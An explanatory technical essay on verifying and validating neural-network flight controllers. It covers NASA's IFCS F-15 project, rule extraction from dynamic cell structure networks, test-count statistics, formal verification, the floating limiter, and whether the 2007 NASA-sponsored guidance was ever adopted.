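Mackall and colleagues expect a network's errors on independent test data to be comparable to its training errors. A reviewer should also ask for a list of the individual errors, sorted by size, with the flight condition for each. If the twenty largest all occur near the speed of sound, the network probably needs more training data there. If they are spread across the flight envelope, noise or too few neurons is a more likely cause.

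Plots can show a ripple or a jump that an average error hides. However, a surface plot has room for only two inputs, and the invented network has four. With ten values for each of the other two, a reviewer would need 100 surfaces for each output, or 400 in total, and few people would examine them all carefully. It is better to plot the conditions in the hazard analysis and those with the largest errors, and check the rest with software. Mackall and colleagues recommend inspecting graphs of the DCS's output and comparing versions of the DCS software.

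### How strongly the outputs respond to the inputs

Sensitivity is the slope of an output as one input changes. For a network with one hidden layer, an engineer can calculate it exactly from the weights. If sⱼ is the total that enters hidden neuron j, the sensitivity of output k to input i is

∂yₖ/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ wⱼᵢ (1 − tanh² sⱼ).

The invented network has 16 of these slopes at every flight condition, one for each input-output pair. Together they form a table called the Jacobian matrix.

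Schumann tried the method on a network with two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output. He trained it on 656 evenly spaced points from a function with two smooth areas and a steep transition between them, like the change from subsonic to supersonic flight. The sensitivity was low in the smooth areas and high in the transition, where he advised close analysis. High sensitivity isn't necessarily an error. The real aircraft may also change quickly there, so the reviewer has to compare the slope with the aerodynamic data.

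Schumann also suggested using sensitivity to decide how many tests to run. Suppose the invented network's fourth output, which must be negative, is −12 at every test point along a 20° range of angle of attack. If the slope never exceeds 3 per degree, the output cannot reach zero within 4° of a test point, so three tests cover the whole range. If the slope can reach 30 per degree, each test covers only 0.4° on either side, and covering the range takes 25 tests.

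In his version of this argument, he uses the slope at the test point and assumes that it changes little nearby. That assumption is weakest at the edge of a steep transition, where the slope can be gentle at the test point but steep a degree away. A safer limit is the sum of the absolute values of vₖⱼwⱼᵢ over all the hidden neurons, which the slope can never exceed because 1 − tanh² sⱼ is never greater than 1. This limit holds for every input, but it is usually much larger than the real slope, so using it requires many more tests.

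### Turning a DCS into rules

Slopes describe a network near one point. Rule extraction attempts to describe all of it, as a list of if-then statements that a person can read and compare with the requirements. Darrah and colleagues found that existing methods were too specific to other kinds of network, so they adapted one called LREX. It was written for radial basis function networks, which resemble the DCS. Their method has four steps:

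1. Train the DCS and record which neuron is nearest to each training record.
2. Group the records that share a nearest neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each variable in each group.
4. Write one rule per group, joining the ranges with "and".

For example, if the records in one group have Mach numbers of 0.61, 0.64 and 0.70, the rule for that group applies only when Mach is between 0.61 and 0.70. The rule ends with the category of its neuron if the network classifies inputs, or with a range for each output if the network learns a continuous function.

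Rules extracted from a network that keeps learning describe it only at the time of extraction. Darrah and colleagues suggested extracting rules repeatedly to follow how the network changes.

### The trial on iris flowers

The team first tried the method on a standard set of 150 records of iris flowers from three species. Each record gives the length and width of a flower's sepals and petals. One extracted rule classified a flower as Virginica if its petals were 4.8 to 6.9 long and 1.4 to 2.5 wide and it met the rule's other conditions.

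The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They randomly divided the records into five sets of 30, trained the DCS on four sets, extracted the rules, and applied both the network and the rules to the fifth set. They repeated this until they had tested on each set once. The rules and the network gave the same answer for 123 of the 150 flowers (82%).

The 82% figure measures how often the rules and the network agree. They can agree on the wrong species, so neither is necessarily 82% accurate. If the network classified 95% of the flowers correctly, the rules could have been right on anything from 77% to 87% of them. In *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, a WVU dissertation that Darrah supervised, Elsarrar (2019) avoids this ambiguity by calculating the network's accuracy, the rules' accuracy and their agreement separately.

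The use of minimum and maximum values may explain much of the disagreement. If a group contains n records, the chance that a new record from the same source falls outside their range on one variable is 2/(n + 1). Suppose the 120 training records formed three groups of 40, one for each species. The chance that a new flower falls outside at least one of four ranges would be

1 − (1 − 2/41)⁴ ≈ 18%.

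This equals the observed disagreement, but the match may be partly a coincidence. The formula treats the four measurements as unrelated, but a flower that is large in one measurement tends to be large in others, and the paper does not give the number of groups. The calculation still shows that a box drawn tightly around 40 records will miss many new ones, even when the network handles them correctly.

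### Rules from the F-15 simulator

The team then trained the DCS on data from WVU's F-15 simulator, with seven inputs and 26 outputs. The outputs were split among five networks, which covered the vertical force, the side force, and the pitching, rolling and yawing moments. Darrah and colleagues published three rules from the pitching network. Some of their figures are rounded in the table.

| Variable | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
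|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.77380 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.81780 |
| Altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack | 2.1508° to 2.4619° | 1.8323° to 2.1414° | 1.2545° to 1.8311° |
| Sideslip | −0.079° to 0.004° | −0.022° to 0.021° | −0.208° to 0.649° |
| Output for angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
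| Output for canard deflection | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 |
| Output for tail deflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An aircraft at Mach 0.7739 satisfies none of these rules, because that speed lies between the ranges of rules 1 and 2. The DCS would still return an answer, since some neuron is always the nearest.

The gaps are much larger when the variables are considered together. Mach 0.75 falls within rule 1 and 19,500 feet within rule 3, but no printed rule covers an aircraft flying at both. The three rules fill about 8.5% of the smallest four-dimensional box containing them all, though other rules from the same network may cover some of the remainder. From rule 1 to rule 3, speed rises while altitude and angle of attack fall. The data therefore probably came from an aircraft gaining speed as it descended, and the rules follow that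 path.

Elsarrar plots extracted rules as boxes on a two-dimensional projection of the DCS, which can make rules appear to conflict when they don't. For example, no input satisfies both rule 2 and rule 3, because their ranges for angle of attack are separate, but their boxes would overlap on a plot of Mach number against altitude.

Readable rules do help a reviewer spot questions that they could easily miss if they saw only the weights. Two of the four outputs, including the one for pitch rate, are exactly zero in all three rules. In Mackall and colleagues' diagram of the IFCS, the online network supplies corrections to the baseline derivatives, so zero means no correction. If the network were meant to supply whole derivatives, a zero for pitch rate would mean that the aircraft did nothing to damp its own pitching.

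### Comparing the rules with the requirements

Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with two IFCS documents, the software requirements and the description of the interfaces. They proposed several uses:

- **Input limits:** the ranges in the rules should stay within those in the requirements. A range for Mach number or altitude that includes zero needs investigation, since neither should ever be zero in flight.
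- **Smoothness:** the outputs should change gradually from one region to the next, even if no requirement states this precisely.
- **Failures:** after a simulated failure, rules that extend beyond the expected inputs show where the project needs more simulation.

The second use works well on the printed rules. The output for canard deflection ends at 0.0030 in rule 1 and starts at 0.0032 in rule 2. Rule 2 ends and the next rule starts at about 0.0080, so there is no sign of a jump.

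The check on input limits can find only violations that are already in the training data, because the rules take their ranges from the smallest and largest values there. A reviewer could find the same violations by sorting the data, without extracting any rules. Darrah and colleagues worried, for example, that developers might start the first two neurons at zero, which is outside the flight envelope, and so distort the regions around them. But a neuron at zero that is never the nearest to any record produces no rule, so the reviewer should look directly at the neurons' positions to find it.

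### Accurate rules or readable rules

Darrah and colleagues called their algorithm a "simplistic attempt" to capture the network's regions. The true region around a neuron is a many-sided shape with sloping sides, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can only approximate it. An exact description is possible. An input v is nearer to a neuron at point a than to one at point b when

2(b − a)·v < |b|² − |a|²,

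where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. One such condition for each neighbouring neuron defines the region completely, so rules in this form would agree with the choice of nearest neuron every time.

Exact rules would also be very hard to read. With four inputs and 12 neighbours, each rule would contain 60 numbers, compared with eight for a box and four for the neuron's position. Darrah and colleagues wrote that such rules might be no easier to understand than the weights. They still planned to fit the true shapes more closely, and to judge the rules for the flight data by how much of the input space they covered and how far their edges lay from the real boundaries. They also planned to turn the method into a software tool with Prologic, a company in Fairmont. NASA's Ames centre was to pay for a feasibility study.

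They also suggested checking the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a model to see whether a property always holds. Rules are much easier to analyse than a network, but a proof about the rules applies to the network only where the two agree. With rules like those from the iris trial, the proof would not cover the network's behaviour in about one case in five.

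Two sets of rules are therefore better than one, with boxes for people to read and exact conditions for a computer to check. Boxes also seem better suited to sorting inputs into categories than to flight derivatives, since a tester can score each answer as right or wrong. Later work on the DCS has included such tasks. *Intrusion Detection Based on Rule Extraction from Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* uses a modified version of LREX to classify attacks on computer networks, and Elsarrar extracted rules about the conditions that lead to forest fires.

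### Generating tests automatically

Taylor's volume of methods has chapters on automated test generation, visualisation and rule extraction. A network runs the same code for every input, so automated tests have to explore its inputs rather than the paths through its code.

A test generator has to choose an input, find the correct output, run the network and compare its output with the correct one. Finding the correct output is often the hardest part, although the F-15's developers could take it from their simulation. Where no simulation exists, a generator can still check general properties, such as whether an output has the right sign or whether a small change in the input causes a large jump in the output.

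The simplest generator picks inputs at random. Suppose the invented network's fourth output is wrongly positive in 0.01% of the input space. The chance that 3,000 random tests find this region is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

A generator that uses the network's slopes can do much better. It starts at a random input and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the output, a method called gradient ascent. If 5% of starting points lead uphill into the faulty region, 60 searches have a 95% chance of finding it. At 50 steps each, these searches run the network the same 3,000 times.

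This works because the output of a tanh network changes smoothly. The output of a DCS may have no slope to follow, and it can jump at the boundary between two neurons. Its generator should instead choose pairs of inputs just on either side of such a boundary and compare the outputs.

### What a run of successful tests proves

A search that finds no fault is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the network will fail in service, because the generator produces inputs meant to cause failures. To estimate that rate, the tester has to draw inputs at random from real use.

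Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of real inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.001. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3/n in general, so a claim of one failure in a million needs about three million successful tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

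Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on what counts as a test. The F-15's pre-trained network ran about 40 times a second. If each run counted as a test, a 0.1% failure rate would allow one wrong output every 25 seconds on average. If a whole flight counted as a test, it would allow one bad flight in a thousand.

The calculation fails if the tests are not independent. At 40 records a second, 3,000 records might be near copies from 75 seconds of steady flight. Or suppose the 3,000 records come from 30 flights, and the network either works throughout a flight or fails throughout it. Then there are only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 9.5%.

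The 0.1% limit on the failure rate also fails if the tests do not match real use. If 1% of flying is near the speed of sound, about 30 of the 3,000 tests will fall there, so the failure rate in that condition could be as high as 9.5%. This is consistent with an overall rate of 0.1% as long as the aircraft rarely flies at those speeds. If a later mission spends half its time there, the overall rate could approach 5%. A safety-critical project should therefore test each dangerous condition separately, with enough tests in each to support its own limit.

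Like other held-out data, the tests lose their value once they have guided changes to the network, so developers who retrain it after a failure need 3,000 new ones. The tester must also be able to recognise every failure, which is difficult if the simulation that supplies the correct answers has the same fault as the training data.

The calculation does not apply to the DCS, because the DCS keeps changing after the tests. A tester can treat an entire flight, including the learning during it, as one test, but 3,000 varied flights would be very expensive even in a simulator. That is a good reason to add operational monitors such as those Cukic, Fuller and colleagues propose in *Run-time assessment of neural network control systems* (2006).

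### What formal verification can now prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system always has a stated property. For a neural network, the property might be that an output stays negative for every input in a given range. Unlike a test, the proof covers all the inputs in that range, including those nobody thought to try.

One approach calculates a range that is certain to contain the output. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

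y = −1.2 + tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5).

The output y must always be negative. Each tanh lies between −1 and 1, so y is certainly below 0.8, but this doesn't prove that y is negative. Using the actual range of x lowers the limit to 0.61, which is still too high because the calculation takes the worst case for each neuron separately, even though the two worst cases occur at opposite ends of the range.

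Dividing the range into smaller pieces reduces this problem:

| Width of each piece | Highest possible output by this method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 |

With pieces 0.25 wide, the limit is negative on every piece, which proves the requirement for the entire range. The true maximum is about −0.28. The margin is large enough that the output would still be negative if the aircraft's version of tanh were wrong by as much as 0.05.

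This example needs eight pieces. Cutting each input's range into eight would produce 4,096 boxes with four inputs and more than a billion with ten. Practical tools use tighter estimates and divide only the boxes that need it, but the computation required still tends to rise steeply with the size of the problem.

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Range calculations like this one belong to the first of its eight categories. Methods in other categories use general-purpose solvers to search for an input that violates the property or prove that none exists. The review found persistent difficulties with large and complex models and with combining verification and training, and a persistent lack of real-world validation.

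For a network as small as the invented one, a proof about the sign of the fourth output over the whole flight envelope is now a realistic goal. A flight project should attempt it, because it would be far stronger evidence than 3,000 successful tests. Engineers would still have to choose the right property to prove, and the proof would not show that the derivatives were accurate unless they also had a trustworthy formula for the correct values.

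A proof about the neurons present in a DCS before take-off could become obsolete as soon as the network learned something. Newcomb's categories also include methods that work during operation, such as runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour, and shielding, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A shield on the DCS could keep each derivative within fixed limits whatever the network had learned. Engineers could then prove that the limits always hold, but a derivative within them could still be wrong for the damaged aircraft.

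## How practical the guidance was for a real project

To carry out a checking task, an engineer has to know what to measure, what result counts as a failure, and what people and materials the work needs. The methods behind the 2007 guidance vary widely in how much of this they specify. The IFCS is the only known project where their use can be judged. NASA's later accounts of it show that the aircraft's safety depended mainly on protections built around the network.

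### What each task demands

The table shows what a separate checking team would face with six of the methods, as the related papers and reports describe them.

| Task | Pass or fail limit | What the team needs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests | The project's error limit, such as the F-15's 15% | Weights, flight software, independent test data | No |
| Review of training data | A minimum number of examples, but no figure for coverage | The data, their source, a subject specialist | No |
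| Choice of structure | An error limit on held-out data | A log of every network the developers tried | Only if the log is missing |
| Convergence | Slopes near zero, within a tolerance the project chooses | Weights and training data | No, though further training is a useful check |
| Rule extraction | Permitted input ranges, but no figure for how well rules and network must agree | Neuron positions and training records | No |
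| Stability monitoring | A threshold the project chooses | A simulator and access to the network's internal state | The network has to learn during the test |

An independent team could check most of a pre-trained network without retraining it, provided the developer hands over the data and the log. The buyer would be wise to require both in the contract, because a developer who kept no log can't produce one later.

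The work also takes a combination of expertise that few ordinary V&V groups would have had. Mackall and colleagues found that, besides network experts, the F-15 project needed a good understanding of aeronautics to choose the inputs for each derivative. A stability proof also needs a specialist in control theory. Mackall and colleagues suggested that the project might need its own verification tools too, such as a network simulator, built independently of the main developers.

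IEEE 1012 scales its tasks with integrity level, but the papers on the network methods offer no similar scale. Darrah and colleagues did not suggest how closely extracted rules should match the network at level 4 compared with level 2. The F-15's pre-trained network flew as Class B software, NASA's category for experimental vehicles. Mackall and colleagues wrote that its specification contained only some of the information required for Class A, the category for manned flight vehicles, and they did not list the rest. A project could devise its own scale for some tasks. If it tolerates one bad flight in 1,000 at one level and one in 100,000 at the next, it needs about 3,000 successful simulated flights at the first level and about 300,000 at the second.

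There seem to be no figures for the hours or money the tasks required. Mackall and colleagues recommended recording planned and actual hours for every network test and review, but published no such figures. They also warned about the effect of independent verification and validation (IV&V) on budgets. Under NASA's draft rules of the time, any manned mission and any programme above $100 million needed IV&V, and the independent team would repeat every V&V step except informal testing.

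Simulation was probably the largest expense. Jacklin called it the backbone of verification in his October 2006 slides, *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, and noted that its cost rises with its realism. He added that a team short of money or time may reject a desirable code change and restrict what the software does instead. Similarly, the IFCS team gave up supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The team tested a small subset of the about 450 test configurations that the cockpit controls allowed.

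### What NASA relied on before flight

The second-generation network added corrections to the commands of a research controller. The flight computers also held a separate conventional controller, which took over whenever the network disengaged. The network was tiny. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, shows a pitch network with seven weights, which multiply inputs such as the angle of attack and the pitch error. In flight, each weight W changed at the rate

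dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W),

where B is the input to that weight, Z is a learning signal calculated from the aircraft's tracking error, G sets the speed of learning and L restrains the weight. Once W is larger than |B|/L, the second term outweighs the first and pushes W back towards zero. A weight can therefore never grow without limit while its input stays bounded. But if B can reach 1 and L is 0.01, the limit is 100, which might be far more than the aircraft can stand.

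This difference between a bounded weight and a safe one may explain an apparent contradiction between two NASA accounts from 2009. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reported that the project tried to prove stability by Lyapunov methods and that the attempt "was not conclusive". Three months later, in July, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) stated that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Jacklin had already explained how both could be true: the theory can show that learning errors have a limit, but calculating that limit requires a detailed model of the real system.

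Even a complete proof would not have covered a computer failure. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers assumed that its output might at any moment jump to an extreme value and stay there, a failure called a hardover. They ran the network as Level B software and put the protection into the four redundant flight computers, which ran Level A software. Burken and Larson conclude that the project did its V&V by limiting the size of the signals that the network's computer could send.

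Simple limits on the aircraft's motion did not work well enough. When the engineers simulated a hardover in pitch, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never triggered.

The team then designed a floating limiter, which puts a moving window around each of the network's commands. Inside the window, a command can change as fast as the control surfaces can follow. The window drifts slowly to re-centre on the command. If the command pushes against the edge, the limiter slows it down, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. After 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, the flight computers return to the conventional controller. With this limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The pilots had asked for a change of no more than 2 g from steady flight,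 which is at 1 g.

For structural loads, the engineers simulated rolls and tight turns, inserting a hardover at a different half-second in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly any condition in which a simulated load exceeded 80% of the design limit, unless a further simulation with recorded pilot inputs showed it below 80%. This is a much better pass or fail test than most of those in the table above, because it is based directly on the hazard, a computer can run it overnight, and the tester doesn't have to interpret the network's weights.

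By April 2009, the limiter had disengaged the network 14 times. When Bosworth prepared his slides, he attributed the safety disengagements seen so far to very aggressive flying. The flights therefore show that the limiter triggered during aggressive flying, but the evidence that it would contain a runaway network comes from simulation.

### Which tasks reached the aircraft

NASA's own project staff carried out the formal V&V at Dryden, so it was not independent. According to Larson and colleagues, the staff wrote a test procedure for each "shall" requirement, and both the test conductor and a witness marked the result as a pass or a fail. The staff fixed some failures with new configuration files. Others would have needed a new version of the flight program, and the team judged these minor, left them in place and worked around them.

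The next table compares the subjects in the 2007 book's contents list with what NASA's accounts describe.

| Subject | On the flight project | In research |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and testing | Witnessed tests of each requirement; the same test case run on the design model, the C code and the flight hardware | – |
| Training data | Selection of inputs for the pre-trained network | – |
| Configuration management | Checksums on the network's settings; a mismatch locked out the research mode | – |
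| Visualisation | Live display of the weights in the control room | – |
| Stability analysis | Attempted, without a conclusive result | WVU's convergence proofs |
| Operational monitors | Floating limiter and flight limits | WVU's stability monitors; NASA's confidence tool |
| Rule extraction | No mention | Iris flowers and F-15 simulator data |

The project used ordinary engineering methods on the aircraft, but most of the methods specific to neural networks stayed in the laboratory. For example, a 2006 NASA paper by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describes NASA's confidence tool, which treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates a range around its output. In a simulated canard failure, the range was narrow beforehand, widened sharply afterwards and then shrank as the network learned, which is how a useful monitor should behave. But the researchers called the work ongoing and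 set no width at which a pilot or computer should switch the network off. Jacklin lists the tool as tested on the IFCS F-15, yet neither of the 2009 accounts includes it among the aircraft's protections.

Gupta and colleagues also explain that a general pass mark is hard to write for a piloted aircraft because the pilot is the final judge, and pilots judge differently depending on the aircraft and the phase of flight. They tried military criteria for pitch response as a substitute. The undamaged aircraft scored in the best category. The simplified model behind those criteria fitted less well for the damaged aircraft with a trained network, and they left that problem for later.

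In the 2006 flights, two pilots rated the aircraft on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With the canards' feedback reversed and halved, the network improved one pilot's rating for precise tracking of a turning aircraft from 3 to 2. With the left stabilator frozen 2° from its normal position, the network worsened the other pilot's ratings for the same task from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 sideways. The network had passed its tests and the limiter kept it safe, but it did not reliably help. This became clear in piloted evaluation, which Mackall and colleagues had recommended in 2002.

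The guidance was partly a record of work already done. Mackall and colleagues drew their advice about training data and testable code from the pre-trained network's flight tests. By September 2003, the IFCS team had also completed a series of evaluation flights that NASA (2003) called a milestone. But ISR wrote its guidance document in 2005, before the flights in which the second-generation network learned to handle simulated failures. ISR programmed that network, so its staff could have added the experience to the 2007 book. The detailed NASA accounts appeared two years later.

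### The sponsor's endorsement

Martha Wetherholt, who managed software assurance and safety at NASA headquarters, endorsed the book by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah. In her endorsement, which the publisher prints with the book, she praised its practical experience and steps and called it a "realistic approach" that NASA was proud to sponsor. She was in a good position to know what assurance staff needed, but she also represented the agency that had paid for the work, and publishers print only praise. She did not mention any project that had used the book or any fault it had helped to find.

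Independent reviews would be a better test, but there seem to be none. A short handbook for a small group of specialists could easily go unreviewed, so their absence is weak evidence about its quality. In October 2006, six months before the book came out, Jacklin, at NASA's Ames centre, still listed process guides for certifying learning systems as work to be done, which is slightly more informative. He may have had a broader guide in mind, since he also wanted it to cover mission-planning software, or he may not have known of ISR's document.

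### Tested practice or one research aircraft

The guidance seems to record practice tested on a real aircraft, at least on requirements, configuration control, simulation and staged testing. ISR's staff had helped to build the IFCS and qualify it for flight, and pilots had relied on it in the air. Few others writing about neural network safety at the time had comparable experience.

For the tasks that make the guidance distinctive, the evidence better supports the view that it generalised from one research system with small networks and strong protections. In the 2006 tests, the second-generation network learned at only one flight condition, 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, and software simulated the failures on a healthy aircraft. When the limiter tripped, the system switched back to a conventional controller that could fly the aircraft well. After real damage, the same switch would leave the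 pilot flying a damaged aircraft on that controller, without the network's help.

The limiter's settings show even more clearly how much the protection depended on the experiment. Larson and colleagues set the window's drift rate separately for each axis and for each type and size of failure. In pitch, the rate ranged from 1 to 90 degrees per second cubed. The engineers could do this because they knew which failure they were about to inject, but nobody knows in advance how an aircraft will be damaged. The 2006 flight team similarly wrote that the amount of tuning the whole controller needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

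A project with a trustworthy fallback could follow the IFCS closely by keeping the network small, limiting its output with better-assured software, and testing those limits against the worst output the network could produce. A project without a fallback would have to rely on the stability proofs, monitors and extracted rules, the parts of the guidance backed by the least experience.

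## Whether anyone adopted the guidance

NASA's flight project cannot count as a use of the 2007 guidance, because most of its work came before the book. After publication, other people could have cited the book, used it on a project, written its tasks into a standard or worked out similar tasks for themselves. Each of these would need different evidence, and the last looks much like adoption from the outside.

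| Claim | Evidence that would show it | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone cited the guidance | An entry in a reference list, and text that shows how the writer used the book | A citation by one of the book's own authors |
| A project used it | A plan or report that names the book and the tasks the team carried out | An endorsement, or a project that came before the book |
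| A standard incorporated it | Tasks for neural networks, with a credit, a shared author or wording from the book | A standard that covers neural networks but draws on other work |
| Others reached similar tasks independently | Similar tasks with different sources behind them | Borrowing without credit |

### Citations

The clearest citation is by Pullum, one of the guidance's own authors. Her article for the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work, lists the 2007 guidance and Taylor's 2005 volume among its primary references. She writes that both predate the spread of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), and that many of their techniques and lessons remain relevant, but deep learning has added unsolved problems.

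The 2007 book followed the processes of IEEE 1012. Pullum's article, in its May 2025 version, does not reuse the book's task list and instead groups the difficulties under requirements, data, models and properties such as safety and robustness. She still wants the training data to cover the conditions of use and engineers to monitor online learning. She includes no tasks for choosing a network's structure or checking that its training converged, and she does not mention rule extraction.

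Pullum's list of methods includes several newer ones, such as metamorphic testing, which helps when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, mirroring the sideslip and rudder deflection of a symmetrical aircraft should reverse the side force without changing its size. A network that breaks this rule is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the correct force. Pullum also includes assurance cases, a broader category that contains safety cases.

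*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), an industry report, is a better test of the book's reach because the people behind the report had good reason to know about the book. It describes a project by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research group at Texas A&M University. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other organisations, and both Boeing and NASA had worked on the IFCS. The members reviewed more than 150 papers for relevance and reported "an apparent dearth of research" on verifying and validating machine learning.

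None of the report's footnotes cites the 2007 guidance, the 2005 volume or their authors. The institute keeps the full list of papers separately, so a member may have come across the book. But the members wrote about a gap in the research without discussing a handbook on that subject, which suggests that few people in the industry knew of it or thought it useful.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2020) provides much weaker evidence. Zhang and Li searched six digital libraries, retrieved 950 papers and selected 83 from 2011 to 2018, a date range that excluded a 2007 book however influential it was. They mention the IFCS as a system that combined pre-trained and online learning networks, so the case study was still known.

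### Use on a project

There seems to be no published account of a project that used the guidance. NASA did record the use of other research. In 2004 it began an initiative to bring new software research into real missions, and it counted a product as a key success when a NASA centre added it to its recommended practices. NASA lists the customer, target and outcome for each of seven early projects. One involved Coverity, a commercial tool that searches code for defects. Coverity found defects that testing had missed in flight software for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, and NASA recorded that the customer would adopt it.

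The neural network guidance is not on that list. This is weak evidence that it went unused, because the list covers only early results and the book came out three years after the initiative began. The guidance was at a disadvantage because NASA could try it only on a project with a neural network, whereas it could run a defect finder on code it already had and see results quickly.

Engineers may have used the guidance without leaving a public record, since companies rarely publish their V&V plans. The book is a short handbook, which makes it suitable as a checklist, and an engineer could have worked through it that way without naming it in any report.

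### IEEE 1012 after 1998

IEEE published the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 in 2005, so the guidance, which appeared in 2007, supplemented an edition that IEEE had already replaced. This mattered little to readers because IEEE had made only minor changes. The 2004 edition came out too early to draw on the book. IEEE could have used ISR's earlier work, but adding tasks for neural networks would have been more than a minor change.

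The 2012 and 2016 editions of the standard came out late enough that they could have drawn on the book. By 2016 the standard covered systems and hardware as well as software, so readers would have had to match the guidance's tasks to a broader standard.

The evidence that these editions have no tasks for neural networks is indirect but fairly good. Pullum describes the book as adapting the "then-current" standard. Her account of present work on AI standards names committees at ISO and SAE International, a safety standard from Underwriters Laboratories, and IEEE's P7000 series on the ethics of autonomous systems, but not IEEE 1012. If IEEE had adopted tasks she helped write, she would have had good reason to mention it.

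NASA's own procedures also suggest that IEEE had not added tasks for neural networks to its standard IEEE 1012 by 2016. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out the goals of the Fairmont facility's work, and its version history traces it to IEEE 1012. The facility revised the framework in 2016 to reflect the standard's security objectives, and it would probably have done the same for any tasks on neural networks. The 2023 version refers to the 2016 edition of the standard, but none of the framework's objectives mentions neural networks or machine learning.

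This reasoning applies only to editions up to 2016. Comparing the task tables of each edition would be stronger evidence, and it is the only good way to judge any later edition.

### The Facility that paid for the work

The Facility had funded the guidance, so its framework was the most natural place for the new tasks. The Facility revised the framework seven times between August 2010 and August 2023. NASA names Van Casdorph as one of the 2016 revision's two authors. He is very probably the ISR staff member of that name whom Mackall and colleagues thanked in 2002. If so, lack of contact with ISR cannot explain why the Facility left neural networks out of the framework.

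Some of the framework's general objectives would still apply to a network. The Facility treats data as part of the software if a program uses them directly and they affect its behaviour, so a network's weights count as software. Analysts must check that developers derived complex algorithms correctly and understand how they did so. They must also check whether the test inputs are a representative sample of all possible inputs and include boundary, rare and invalid cases.

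Other objectives are written for ordinary code. Analysts have to ensure that the appropriate parts of the source code represent every requirement in their scope, and that the code adds no unrequested capability. Tracing requirements to a network's weights would be as hard for them as for a user of the 1998 standard.

The framework mostly lists goals, and the Facility keeps nearly all the tasks and methods for reaching them elsewhere. The Facility may therefore have internal instructions for neural networks, perhaps including some of ISR's work. The public framework shows only that NASA did not include tasks for neural networks in its general goals for independent checking.

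### NASA's current rules for AI

In September 2022, NASA approved NASA-STD-8739.8B, a version of its software assurance standard that contains its IV&V requirements. The Facility then revised the framework to match the standard but added no objective for neural networks, which suggests that the standard has no specific IV&V requirement for them.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* supports that reading. It recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses "until Agency policy evolves", unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It also tells managers that nobody yet has a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles.

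This advice is a topic in NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, which is probably where a NASA engineer would now look. Its requirements and checklist overlap with the older guidance. NASA wants projects to explain why AI suits the problem, document where the data came from, record every version of the data and the model, and validate the model on data beyond the training and test sets. NASA also warns that ordinary code coverage does not apply to a neural network, so the team has to show that each component affects the output. For the invented network, a tester could switch off the ten hidden neurons one at a time and measure how much the four outputs change. This would reveal any neuron that has no effect on the outputs, but not whether the outputs are correct.

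Neither the requirements nor the checklist refers to the 2007 guidance. Much of the topic concerns large language models and agents (AI systems that plan and act using software tools). Their hazards include fluent but false answers and unsafe use of tools, which ISR had no reason to consider for a flight controller.

### Similar tasks from different sources

Redman and colleagues also arrived at many of the tasks in the older work. Their proposed life cycle starts with requirements and separate data sets for training, testing and verification. Developers then choose the model's type and structure, train it, remove unnecessary neurons, test it and check the finished code on the target hardware. The table compares their proposals with NASA's current advice and Pullum's article.

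| Subject | Redman and colleagues | NASA | Pullum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | Explain the choice | Assess whether AI suits the problem | – |
| Training data | Cover the whole range of expected operation | Document origin and how well the data represent real use | Cover the conditions of use |
| Structure | Explain the type and structure; remove unneeded parts | Record the reasons for configuration choices | – |
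| End of training | Set stopping criteria that avoid overfitting | Count the training cycles needed for convergence, as a measure of complexity | – |
| Learning after delivery | Avoid it; certify each retrained version again | Set limits on changes in the data that trigger retraining | Monitor it so that it does not lead to unsafe states |
| Readable behaviour | Try to rebuild the network as a model people can read | Make models transparent and traceable | Assure interpretability |

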